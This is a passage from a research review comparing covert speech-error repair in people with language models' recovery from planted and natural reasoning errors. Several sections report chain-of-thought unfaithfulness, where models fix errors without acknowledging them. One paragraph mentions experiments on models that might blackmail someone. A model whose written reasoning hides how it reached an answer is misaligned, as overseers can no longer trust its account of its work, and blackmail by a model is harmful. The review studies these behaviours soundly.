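The first of these exceptions largely reconciles their result with the taboo studies. In the German SLIP experiments, participants looked at the critical pair for 1.2 seconds before they had to say it. This gave them time to form the obscene plan, reject it and prepare the right one, though the later start on taboo trials suggests that they sometimes needed a little longer. Speakers in a fast tongue twister have only a fraction of a second before the next word is due.

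So the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Speakers rarely stop a mispronunciation in time when they talk quickly, but they probably can when they have a second to prepare. Researchers still don't know how often speakers replace a wrong word before saying it in ordinary conversation. This is a large gap because nearly all the error repairs in Levelt's recordings corrected a wrong word, while the best experiments on covert repair use single consonants.

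### Listening to the plan or sensing a conflict

According to perceptual loop theory, people check their own speech with the system they use to understand others. If so, people with brain damage who still understand speech well should also notice their own errors, and those who can't understand speech should miss them.

Several patients are exceptions to this rule. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe people who miss their own speech errors although they understand speech well, and some of them catch other people's errors. They also describe the opposite case, a woman who could hear but had lost almost all ability to understand speech or other sounds. She corrected, or tried to correct, many of her mispronunciations but ignored her errors of meaning.

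Another patient, known as G., noticed 84% of mispronunciations in a listening task, close to the 86% that healthy people noticed. G. often mispronounced words when speaking, and only 38% of attempts to repair these errors succeeded. Masking noise did not affect G.'s self-monitoring, but it made healthy people worse at monitoring their own speech.

G.'s 38% depends on fixing errors as well as noticing them, so it is less direct evidence than the first two cases. The same caution applies to any study that counts corrections. *SPACER* (Upadhye, Li and Futrell, 2025) compared speakers' corrections in recorded telephone conversations with the edits that 66 readers made to the same sentences. Speakers were less likely to correct a word when readers could work out what the speaker had meant. Healthy speakers may therefore notice some errors without correcting them, and some patients may do the same.

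Results from larger patient studies are also mixed. Nickels and Howard found no link between understanding and self-correction in 15 patients with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Roelofs reanalysed their data and found that patients who were better at producing sounds were also better at perceiving them. Still, it is hard to see how the woman who couldn't understand speech could have corrected her pronunciation by listening to herself, even inwardly.

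Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011) proposed a monitor that doesn't involve understanding. It is based on a network model of word production, with one layer of units for words and another for sounds. When a speaker wants to say "cat", the unit for "cat" becomes active, but related words such as "dog" and "rat" receive some activation too. Normally one unit ends up far more active than the others. When the speaker makes an error, two or more units tend to be highly active at once, at similar levels. The researchers call this conflict. In their proposal, a general control system in the brain detects conflict as a sign of a possible error, without needing information about which word was intended.

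In simulations, a suitable threshold for conflict caught about half the errors and raised a false alarm on less than 1% of correct words. When the researchers fitted the model to how well individual patients produced words, it predicted how well those patients detected their own errors. This explains why self-monitoring correlates with skill in producing speech and not with skill in understanding it.

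Even a false-alarm rate just under 1% could produce nearly 20 false alarms in 2,000 words. If a speaker made one error in every 1,000 words, the monitor would catch only about one error in that stretch, so most of the hesitations it caused would occur without an error.

Brain recordings provide independent support for a monitor of this kind. Electrodes pick up a characteristic signal about 50 to 150 ms after people begin a wrong response, and it seems to come from the anterior cingulate cortex. The signal appears in both language tasks and simple button-pressing tasks, and doesn't depend on whether the person is aware of the error. But when Acheson and Hagoort measured it in the same people across three tasks, the results for a tongue twister didn't correlate with those for the other two. The brain may use the same principle in different places rather than a single monitor for everything.

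The main weakness of the conflict account is that it explains only how speakers detect their errors. Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that it doesn't explain how the speaker then finds the right word, or whether this can happen before the wrong one is spoken. It also doesn't cover errors in other people's speech.

Nooteboom and Quené respond to the first of these objections by suggesting that the correction is usually a competing word that was already active, so the speaker doesn't need to build it from scratch. In *Testing a Theory of Repairing Segmental Speech Errors*, they reexamined two SLIP experiments with 230 participants. When speakers repaired the exact slip that the task had primed, 86% of the stops came early enough to count as inner detection, compared with 36% for other errors, including multiple ones. They propose that priming makes the right form and one wrong form highly active,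 so the conflict is easy to detect and the correction is readily available.

If so, people catch errors early less often in everyday speech than SLIP experiments suggest, because the SLIP task supplies the correction. Overall, the patient evidence favours conflict monitoring over perceptual loop theory for the inner check. Neither theory is generally accepted, and in 2025 Upadhye and colleagues still described the mechanism as contested.

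### Hesitation as a side effect of repair

If covert repairs disturb the flow of speech, researchers might be able to count them after all. *The covert repair hypothesis* treats hesitations and repetitions as side effects of these repairs and explains their different forms by what people do in overt repairs. A speaker who stops and goes back to the start of a word will repeat its first sound, while one who stops and adds an editing term will say "uh".

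Postma and Kolk extended this to stuttering. On their account, people who stutter are worse at producing error-free speech plans, and repeatedly repairing those plans interrupts their speech. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people who stutter make more errors in inner speech and that their stuttering comes from repairing those errors.

In *Investigating the inner speech of people who stutter*, Brocklehurst and Corley (2011) found that, at the same speaking rate, people who stutter made more errors in working out the sounds of words than people who do not. But the results did not support the idea that everyday stuttering stems from covert repairs of those errors.

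Nooteboom and Quené argue from their tongue-twister experiments that covert repairs of sounds are rare. If they are right, such repairs can explain at most a small part of fluent speakers' ordinary hesitation. Covert repairs of word choice or grammar, which the experiments didn't cover, could still explain more of it. Even then, a hesitation could not establish a covert repair by itself, as Levelt's work on colour names suggested, though it could support other evidence of one.

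### What establishes a repair that nobody hears

The case for an unspoken repair rests on the absence of an expected error and an independent measurement showing that the error was under way. The taboo studies are persuasive to the extent that they provide both.

The absence of an error doesn't by itself show that a speaker caught it. Slips form real words more often than chance would predict, and one explanation is that speakers silently reject plans that aren't words. This fits with SLIP experiments in which the tendency disappears when the other items are nonsense words, as if speakers had relaxed the check. But Oppenheim and Dell found the same tendency in slips during silent recitation, where nothing had to pass a final check before being spoken. The sounds of a word may instead reinforce each other during planning, in which case the missing nonsense slips never formed.

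A trace of a taboo word, such as a raised skin response or a late answer, is also not enough to show that an error was repaired. It shows that the word had some effect, but the speaker may never have been close to saying it. When words compete, there is no sharp line between repairing an error and choosing correctly in the first place. If the wrong word was briefly active and lost, most people would call that normal word choice, so calling it a repair requires evidence that the wrong word was ahead at some point.

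The two parts should also come from the same trials, but so far they don't. In the 2020 experiment, participants made neutral slips on 0.91% of trials and taboo slips on 0.43%. If both kinds were equally likely to form, the extra suppression affected about one taboo trial in 200. The brain signal and the delays in speaking, however, are averages over all usable or correct trials, so they could reflect a little extra caution on every taboo trial and be unrelated to the few on which a slip was about to happen.

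A better test would measure on each trial how close the wrong word came to being spoken, then check whether the speaker's answer changed accordingly. This is difficult with people because they can't repeat the same moment. With a language model, researchers can choose the error, run the same text repeatedly, and record the hidden states each time.

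## Planted errors: how models recover from mistakes put into their reasoning

The basic experiment starts from a chain of thought that leads to the right answer. The researcher changes one number in it, deletes everything after that number and has the model continue. If the model carried the wrong number forward, its final answer would be wrong, so a right answer means that the model recovered from the error. The researcher can then read the continuation to see whether the model mentioned the error.

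In one problem that Yee and colleagues used, Josie has 10 acres of grapes, each acre yields 5 tons a year, and each ton makes 2 barrels of wine. The researchers changed the 5 in the model's working to a 7. The model then multiplied 10 acres by 5 tons and gave the correct answer, 100 barrels, leaving the 7 in the text without commenting on it.

As in the SLIP task, the researcher knows in advance what the error is. But a planted error is already in the text when the model takes over, so the researcher can observe overt and unacknowledged repairs but not repairs made before output.

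### Errors that are easier or harder to fix

Yee and colleagues tested three older models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. For each model and each of four sets of school maths problems, they sampled 300 problems that the model had solved correctly. They discarded any altered solution in which the wrong number did not affect the answer.

Three annotators then read the continuations that reached the right answer and sorted them by how the model had recovered. The group that the researchers call faithful is broader than their definition suggests. It includes recoveries in which the model writes that something is wrong, but also unacknowledged repairs, in which it redoes the calculation or writes the right number without comment. The faithful rates below are therefore upper limits on overt repair, and the unfaithful rates are lower limits on unacknowledged repair.

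In the first experiment, the researchers added either 1 or 101 to a number, on the assumption that a larger error is easier to notice. These are the results for GSM8K, a widely used set of word problems:

| Model | Error | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
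| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from larger errors. Claude 3 Opus recovered from 90% of them but acknowledged at most 2%.

The second experiment tested whether models recover more often when they have reason to expect mistakes. The researchers replaced ten non-digit characters earlier in the working to make it look carelessly typed. On GSM8K this raised Claude's recoveries from 70% to 99%, nearly all of them unfaithful, and Llama's from 42% to 52%. GPT-4's total rose only from 79% to 83%, but its faithful recoveries rose from 52% to 69%.

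In another condition, the researchers left the working clean and asked the models to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes. Claude's faithful recoveries on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16%, while its total recoveries rose only from 70% to 77%.

The third experiment, with GPT-4 alone, varied how easily the model could find the right number. A copied number, like Josie's 5 tons, also appears in the question or earlier in the working. A calculated number appears for the first time at the point of the error, so the model has to work it out again. In the hardest condition, the researchers changed a calculated number in two places, which gave the model more reason to trust the wrong value. Each cell gives the faithful rate first and the unfaithful rate second:

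| Problem set | Copied number | Calculated number | Calculated number, wrong twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 73% / 27% | 68% / 9% | 25% / 7% |
| ASDiv | 67% / 31% | 51% / 23% | 16% / 36% |
| SVAMP | 68% / 30% | 55% / 21% | 14% / 41% |
| GSM8K | 58% / 37% | 52% / 27% | 13% / 14% |

Repeating the error cut faithful recoveries sharply in every set. Unfaithful recoveries halved on GSM8K but nearly doubled on SVAMP.

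These figures leave out partial repairs. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in both places where it appeared. When GPT-4 added the amounts, it used the correct $125 for Samantha without comment but kept the $173 it had worked out for Daisy from the wrong figure. It answered $398 instead of $400. Because the final answer was wrong, the researchers counted this as no recovery.

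### Do acknowledged and silent recoveries have different causes?

Yee and colleagues conclude that distinct mechanisms produce faithful and unfaithful recoveries, because the same change to a model's reasoning can make faithful recoveries more frequent and unfaithful ones less frequent. They borrow this form of argument from neuropsychology, where researchers infer that two abilities depend on different mechanisms if something affects one and not the other.

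A single mechanism could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a model has one internal signal that something is wrong, and it fixes the error silently when the signal is weak but comments on it when the signal is strong. A larger error would strengthen the signal and turn some silent recoveries into acknowledged ones, as happened with GPT-4. Repeating an error would weaken the signal and do the reverse, as happened on SVAMP. Claude 3 Opus would comment only when the signal was very strong. The counting adds to the effect because each recovery is classed as either silent or acknowledged, so when a model recovers from nearly every error, a rise in one group forces a fall in the other.

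The results for copied numbers fit this account less well. GPT-4 recovered from 95–99% of those errors, so the signal should have been strong and the model should have commented often. But the faithful share of recoveries was lower than for calculated numbers in all four sets, by 15 points on MultiArith (73% against 88%) and by five points or less on the others. One likely reason is that the model can reread a copied number in the question without needing to notice that the working disagrees with it.

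The experiments show that how often a model reports errors can change without much change in how often it corrects them, as happened when Claude was asked to be careful. The experiments provide weaker evidence that models have two separate ways of correcting errors.

### Wrong reasoning, right answer

The egg problem, in which a model reached $20 in its reasoning and then answered $18, comes from a larger test of reasoning models by Phan and colleagues. They asked GPT-5 to write the opening of a solution as if thinking aloud, make an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible step and stop there. They put this opening at the start of the reasoning trace and let the tested model continue. Every model received the same opening for each problem.

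They tested Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, smaller models trained on R1's reasoning. In 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K, the distilled models gave the right answer after a trace that ended in a wrong one. The trace itself ended correctly in fewer than 6% of cases. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the distilled models recovered after a wrong trace in 41% to 59% of cases.

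Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within its trace in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases. It recovered only after the trace in 20.1% of GSM8K cases. For MATH500, the main text gives this figure as 10.8%, but a table in the appendix gives 5.8%.

Phan and colleagues counted a trace as an explicit correction when a small grading model judged that its conclusion matched the correct answer. They did not check whether the wording acknowledged the error. A trace that contained 3 + 4 = 6 and then continued with 16 − 7 = 9, without comment, would count as explicit. Qwen3-4B's 42.7% therefore mixes overt and unacknowledged repairs in unknown proportions.

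The hidden category has the opposite problem. It requires only a wrong conclusion in the trace and a right final answer, so it would include an answer that openly said the trace was mistaken. The examples the researchers print contain no such admission, but the researchers do not report how many answers did. Still, the R1 figures show that these models often did not correct the planted error before the trace ended.

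### Memory, recalculation or detection

A model can reach the right answer after a wrong trace without noticing the error, either by solving the problem again or by remembering the answer from training. Phan and colleagues ran several variants to test these explanations. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems in which the trace was wrong and the final answer right:

| Variant | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
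| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| Newly written problems | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question hidden | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Trace closed straight after the error | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| "Wait" added to the trace | 3% | 22% | 31% | 30% |

The test for memory is convincing. GPT-5 rewrote each problem with new names and numbers while keeping the same steps, so that Janet's eggs became Carlos's oranges. The models could not have memorised answers to problems that did not exist before, and they still recovered at high rates. (Phan and colleagues do not explain why Qwen3-4B did so much better on the new problems.)

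The tests of whether the model solves the problem again are much weaker. To stop the model from rereading the question, the researchers hid it and left only the trace. But in their egg problem, the trace still contains every number needed, so the model can add 3 and 4 again. Hiding the question shows that the model can recover without rereading it, but not that the model detected the error in the sum.

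Forcing the answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above" does not make the model rely on its trace either. In the printed example, the model writes the phrase and then solves the whole problem from the beginning. But the phrase lowered recovery from 54% to 32% for R1-32B on MATH500, so some of the original recoveries probably depended on the model not following its trace.

The researchers also print R1-32B's response to the egg problem without a planted error, and it too favours recalculation. The model still redoes every sum after the trace has ended, so it seems to set out its final answers this way whether or not anything has gone wrong.

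In one variant, the researchers closed the trace immediately after the planted error. On MATH500, the R1 models then recovered in 41.6%, 58.0% and 53.8% of cases, compared with 41.0%, 58.2% and 53.8% in the standard version. What the models wrote in the trace after the error made almost no difference, as one would expect if they solved the problem again after the trace ended.

The experiment therefore shows that these models often correct planted errors without acknowledging them, but it doesn't show whether they detect the errors. One check would be to compare how often the final answer redoes the same step after a correct trace and after one with an error planted in that step. If the rates were equal, the models would be redoing the step regardless of the error, so the recalculation would not be evidence of detection. Phan and colleagues look for more direct evidence in the models' hidden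 states, as later sections describe.

The variant with "Wait" also shows that an announced check can be misleading. Adding the word lowered the rate of late recovery on GSM8K, which the researchers attribute to models fixing the error in the trace instead. But in their printed example, the model writes "Wait, that doesn't seem right", repeats that 16 minus 6 is 10, and keeps the $20. It then gives the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the change.

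### How much recovery varies between models

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, by Silver and colleagues, compares a wider range of models. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered something in this opening, such as a number or an operator, and the original model continued from the altered version.

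The seven models solved between 88% and 96% of the GSM8K problems when their reasoning was left unaltered. When it was altered, the three smallest solved only 9% to 12%. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, neither marketed as a reasoning model, solved 42% and 43%. The reasoning models QwQ 32B Preview and R1 solved 66% and 89%. Some models can therefore recover from errors without special training in reasoning, though the small ones rarely do. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from differences between model families.

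The wording of the planted text also mattered for one model. When all seven models continued from an altered opening that Llama wrote, QwQ's success fell from 66% to 24%, while that of the other six changed by only a few points. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ started its usual checking only when the opening was in a familiar style. This is a reason for caution about the low rate of correction in the R1 traces, because GPT-5 wrote the text those models continued, though with instructions to imitate a reasoning model.

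The study prints examples of both overt and unacknowledged repair but does not count them, because the grader checked only final answers. The smallest unacknowledged repair comes from Gemma 2 27B. Its altered working gave two people's combined weight as "125 pounds - 498 pounds", and the model continued with "= 623 pounds", adding the numbers without correcting the minus sign.

In one example of overt repair, Llama 3.3 70B was working out how many flats in a building were empty. The researchers had changed the number of flats per floor in its reasoning from 8 to 6, and the model carried on until it reached 67.5 occupied flats. It then wrote that there cannot be half a flat, went back to the question and corrected the number. The impossible result prompted the repair, several steps after the error. The model might not have corrected a planted error that led to a whole number.

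### The same error in someone else's words

A model that fails to recover from a planted error may not know enough to fix it, or may know enough and still not do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by placing the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model then answers. The errors range from false sums like 1 + 1 = 3 to mistakes that another model made on mathematics problems.

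Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. This figure is the relative drop in the share of errors that models correct when the errors are in their own replies rather than in the user's messages. A model that corrected 80% of the errors in the user's messages and 28.4% of those in its own replies would have a blind spot of 64.5%, but it would leave 71.6% of the errors in its replies uncorrected.

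The result also holds for larger models and for tasks other than arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, and the open models averaged 62.8% on problems such as logical deduction and tracking objects.

Part of the gap may come from the layout of a conversation. In Tsui's simplest example, the model's reply already reads "The answer is 3" when the model takes over, and it ends its turn. When the user writes the same thing, the model has to reply, and correcting the wrong sum is an obvious way to do so. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose turn contains the error from the effect of where the error comes in the conversation, and limits the claim to the role under which the text appears.

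Tsui compares the result to the bias blind spot, the tendency to overlook one's own biases, but speech is a closer comparison. People may also catch more errors in other people's speech than in their own. Healthy listeners noticed 86% of mispronunciations in the listening task described earlier, while Levelt's speakers corrected only 46% of their own wrong colour names. But these figures come from different kinds of error, and a speaker may notice a mistake without correcting it. A proper comparison would test the same people on the same errors in their own speech and in someone else's, as Tsui did with models' output.

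### Adding "Wait" and other expressions of doubt

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own replies without "Wait" and 79.3% with it, close to the 89.4% it reached in reasoning mode. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix most of these errors.

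Tsui traces the failure to training data. In five sets of ordinary training conversations, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though very few of the examples were mathematical.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on the multi-step problems, and Tsui says they correct errors as they write. The scores can't confirm this, because they depend only on the final answer. Phan and colleagues also tested one of these models, the 8B version of R1, and found that it rarely corrected the planted error in its trace, even when its final answer was correct.

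Expressions of doubt can also help models recover from errors that nobody planted. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) took failed solutions by two Qwen3 models, cut them off at various points and let the models continue. Adding a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure" helped them recover, although it gave no hint of what was wrong. The advantage over simply continuing grew towards the end of the solution, where the models almost never recovered without the phrase.

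Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured both the benefit and the harm of such doubt. Four models solved maths problems while stating their confidence after each step, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in each solution. At that step, the models' stated confidence averaged between 95% and 99.9%. The models' correction rate was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher when Theron replaced the stated confidence with 10% than when it was 95%. But when Theron inserted the same 10% confidence after correct steps, the models abandoned valid reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by as much as 22.8 points.

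"Wait" helps a model that has made an error but may harm one that hasn't. Tsui's test cannot measure this harm because every item contains an error. A researcher who plants an error knows it is there, but a model working alone would first have to detect an error to know that "Wait" would be useful.

### Planted errors and a model's own

If models rarely correct themselves because they have seen few corrections, one remedy is to add artificial corrections to their training data. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku. They took correct solutions and inserted wrong steps into a fifth of them, following each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the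 correction, but not the mistake.

The models learned to catch planted errors very well. The researchers then tested them on more natural errors, made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. Recognition fell from 94% to 8% for Qwen2.5 on sudoku, and from 83% to 20% for Gemma 3 on multiplication. Qwen2.5 did best on multiplication, where it still recognised 78% of the natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. Overall accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication, and by about ten on sudoku for two of the three models.

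For multiplication, the planted mistakes included the kinds that models make on their own. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, and in at least 95% of cases one of them matched the model's mistake exactly. Unrealistic training errors therefore do not explain why the models failed to recognise many of these mistakes where they occurred naturally.

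The location of the errors probably matters more. Wu and colleagues planted errors at random steps, most of which the model would have got right, so recalculating such a step gives a different result from the one in the text. A model's own errors come at steps it tends to get wrong, so recalculating may produce the same mistake again. This fits Qwen2.5's behavior on multiplication, where it repeated the original error in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, sometimes immediately after writing that it had made one.

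This explanation also applies to the unacknowledged repairs that Phan and colleagues found. A reasoning model can easily add 3 and 4, so solving the egg problem again gets rid of the planted 6. If the model had reached 6 by itself, a second attempt would be less likely to help.

Success on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a training method teaches models to correct their own. Tsui's training on reasoning examples reduced a blind spot, but this was measured with errors inserted into the model's replies. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to check their own solutions helped them recover from mistakes during reasoning, but GPT-4.1 had inserted the mistakes used in the test. Both methods may also work on natural errors, but these tests didn't measure that. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected,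 and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Models can also correct planted text because it is unlike their own writing. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited the reasoning of models in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences from a person or another model had little effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Replacement sentences sampled from the model itself, at the same point in its reasoning, changed its behaviour far more. Some recoveries in planted-error experiments may therefore be reactions to text that the model would never have written.

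Finally, arithmetic mistakes are only one way for reasoning to fail. Yee and colleagues examined 74 flawed solutions that GPT-4 had produced without interference, and seven contained calculation errors like the ones they had planted. As they say, this is preliminary evidence that such errors occur naturally, but most of the failures were of other kinds.

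## Ordinary output: how often models correct themselves without being provoked

When nobody has planted an error, researchers have to find a model's mistakes before they can count how many it repaired. Most answers to school maths problems contain no mistakes, so a low rate of repair among all answers is weak evidence of how often a model repairs the mistakes it makes.

### A search for silent corrections

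An appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports a search for restoration errors, mistakes that a model corrects in a later step without saying so. Five non-reasoning models from 2024 each answered about 23,000 maths and physics problems once, in numbered steps.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the judge. It first checked whether the final answer was right and whether each step was correct. Then, with the whole solution in view, it separated mistakes that the model silently corrected from mistakes that it carried forward and from steps that played no part in the answer. Finally, it re-examined each suspected silent correction separately. The table gives the number of correct answers that still contained one, and their share of all correct answers:

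| Problem set | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 3 (0.04%) | 9 (0.12%) | 1 (0.01%) | 6 (0.08%) | 0 (0.00%) |
| MATH | 207 (1.97%) | 195 (2.07%) | 178 (1.85%) | 110 (1.14%) | 48 (0.44%) |
| MMLU (maths and physics) | 13 (0.94%) | 28 (2.14%) | 15 (1.12%) | 9 (0.70%) | 3 (0.22%) |

The researchers illustrate the pattern with a word problem. Raj cut some bananas from a tree, leaving 100 on it. He has eaten 70 of the bananas he cut and has twice as many left in his basket. The question is how many the tree had at first. GPT-4o called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if the basket is empty. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, without comment, and reached the right total of 310.

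That may have been just a wrong symbol, since none of the later working used the bad equation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a more substantial mistake in a problem about two film stars, Wayne and Bernadette, driving to a premiere. It wrote that Bernadette must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives, leaving out her own 16-minute drive. In the next step it gave the correct figure, 21 minutes, but the 9 stayed in the text.

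The researchers nevertheless call this a negative result. They wanted evidence that a model's real reasoning differs from what it writes, but concluded they had found only cases of likely contamination, where the test questions were probably in the training data. A model that remembers an answer can reach it despite a wrong step.

Their evidence for contamination is weak, as they acknowledge. It is mainly that two other models, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recalled details of old problems from the Putnam, a university maths competition that was not part of the search. A silent correction still counts as an unacknowledged repair even if the model made it from memory.

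The judge's reliability is a bigger worry. Of the five flagged GSM8K answers printed in the appendix, only the two above clearly replace a wrong statement with a right one. In another, Gemini calculates that a gardener ends up with nine plants. The judge flags the step that produces this number, but nine is correct and Gemini never changes it. Another is from DeepSeek V3, although the table lists no flagged GSM8K answers for that model. That answer contains an explicit statement that the problem seems to have an error. Only 19 GSM8K answers were flagged across all five models, so a few misjudgements would change the rates a lot.

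The judge could also have missed repairs. It excluded mistakes in steps that the final answer didn't use, which might include cases like the egg problem, where the model ignores its wrong sum and recalculates. Models are also poor at finding errors in long reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 40.8% on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The texts in that test were much longer than these solutions, so the judge here probably did better, but nobody knows by how much.

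The rates are probably higher on MATH because its problems are harder, so models make more mistakes that they can correct. The table can't show whether models are more likely to repair a given mistake on MATH than on GSM8K, because it compares repairs with correct answers, not with mistakes.

### The share of wrong traces that end in a right answer

Phan and colleagues ran the same four reasoning models without a planted error, which makes the fairer calculation possible. On GSM8K, R1-8B reached a wrong conclusion in its trace and then gave a wrong answer in 15.6% of runs. In another 1.9%, the trace was wrong and the answer right. The trace was therefore wrong in 17.5% of runs, and the model recovered in

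1.9 / 17.5 ≈ 11%

of them. The same calculation for every model gives:

| Problem set | Model | Wrong trace | Wrong trace, right answer | Share of wrong traces recovered | Right trace, wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | R1-8B | 17.5% | 1.9% | 11% | 0.7% |
| GSM8K | R1-14B | 7.3% | 0.5% | 7% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | R1-32B | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 0.5% |
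| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| MATH500 | R1-8B | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| MATH500 | R1-14B | 4.5% | 0.4% | 9% | 0.0% |
| MATH500 | R1-32B | 2.6% | 0.2% | 8% | 0.0% |

The MATH500 percentages are based on very few recoveries, since 0.2% of 500 problems is one problem. The GSM8K numbers are somewhat larger, but only R1-8B has more than a handful.

The raw recovery rates are low partly because more than 80% of the runs in every column had a right trace, which left the model no error to recover from. As a share of wrong traces, R1-8B's recovery rate on GSM8K was about 11% for natural errors and a little under 60% for planted ones. These rates differ by a factor of about five, whereas the raw rates (1.9% and 55%) differ by a factor of nearly 30. Phan and colleagues rely on the low raw rates when they conclude that models do not use their ability to criticise their own work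 unless someone plants an error.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from where the errors occur, as in the multiplication and sudoku experiments. For example, a model that has misread a question may misread it again when writing the answer.

Selection also matters. In an ordinary run, the model can correct mistakes throughout the trace, so the traces that end up wrong contain the mistakes it failed to catch. The R1 models seldom corrected the planted error inside the trace, so nearly all of those errors, including the easy ones, were still there when the final answer began.

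Some natural "errors" may also come from flaws in the benchmark. If a question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong, a sensible trace will count as wrong, and a model that repeats the trace's conclusion will appear to have failed to recover.

### Grading mistakes

A grading mistake can also look like a repair. Phan and colleagues used a very small model, xVerify-0.5B-I, to grade each trace's conclusion and the final answer separately. If both were correct but the grader marked the trace's conclusion wrong, the run would look like a silent recovery.

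Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *xVerify* that this grader is 94.64% accurate on maths, so its error rate of about 5% is larger than any of the raw recovery rates. But it can't have made independent mistakes at that rate here, because the trace and answer verdicts would then have disagreed in about 10% of runs, and they disagreed in at most 2.6%. Either the grader usually made the same mistake in both verdicts, or these answers were easier to grade than those in its own test, which included deliberately awkward formats.

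The last column of the table, which shows how often a right trace is followed by a wrong answer, provides a rough check on the recovery figures. This pattern is the reverse of a recovery, and a grading mistake can produce either one just as easily. For R1-32B on GSM8K, both rates are 0.5%, so grading mistakes could account for all of its apparent recoveries. For R1-8B, subtracting the last column's 0.7% from both the recoveries and the wrong traces leaves recoveries in 1.2% of runs, or about 7% of the remaining wrong traces.

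This correction assumes that the grader misjudges traces and answers equally often. Traces are longer and messier, so it may misjudge them more often, which would lower the figure further. But some of the reversals may be real failures to copy the right answer. R1-8B probably recovered silently from between 0% and 10% of its wrong traces.

These figures cover only repairs made after the trace. If a reasoning model makes a mistake halfway through its trace and silently corrects it before the end, its conclusion is correct and the run looks the same as one with no mistake.

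### How often a check changes the answer

*First Try Matters* tracks the possible final answers in each solution, because searching for "wait" is not enough to count visible corrections. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and had another model mark every point where a solution reached a possible final answer. They counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection. People who checked 426 of the marked answers agreed with 94% of them.

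More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the models' tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

As with the silent recoveries, the 2% needs a better denominator, because the current one includes reflections that followed a right answer. The models reflected more on the easier problems, where their first answer was more often right. The count also treats a wrong answer followed by a right one as corrective whether or not the model mentions the change. It leaves out any mistake that a model fixed before reaching its first answer.

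*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate that *First Try Matters* lacks. Eleven recent models were given 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase through pictures and the arrangement of characters. When a model's first answer was wrong, it ended with the right one in 3.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 22.8% (Qwen 3.8 Max) of cases. When the first answer was right, some models never abandoned it, but MiniMax M3 abandoned it in 11.1% of cases.

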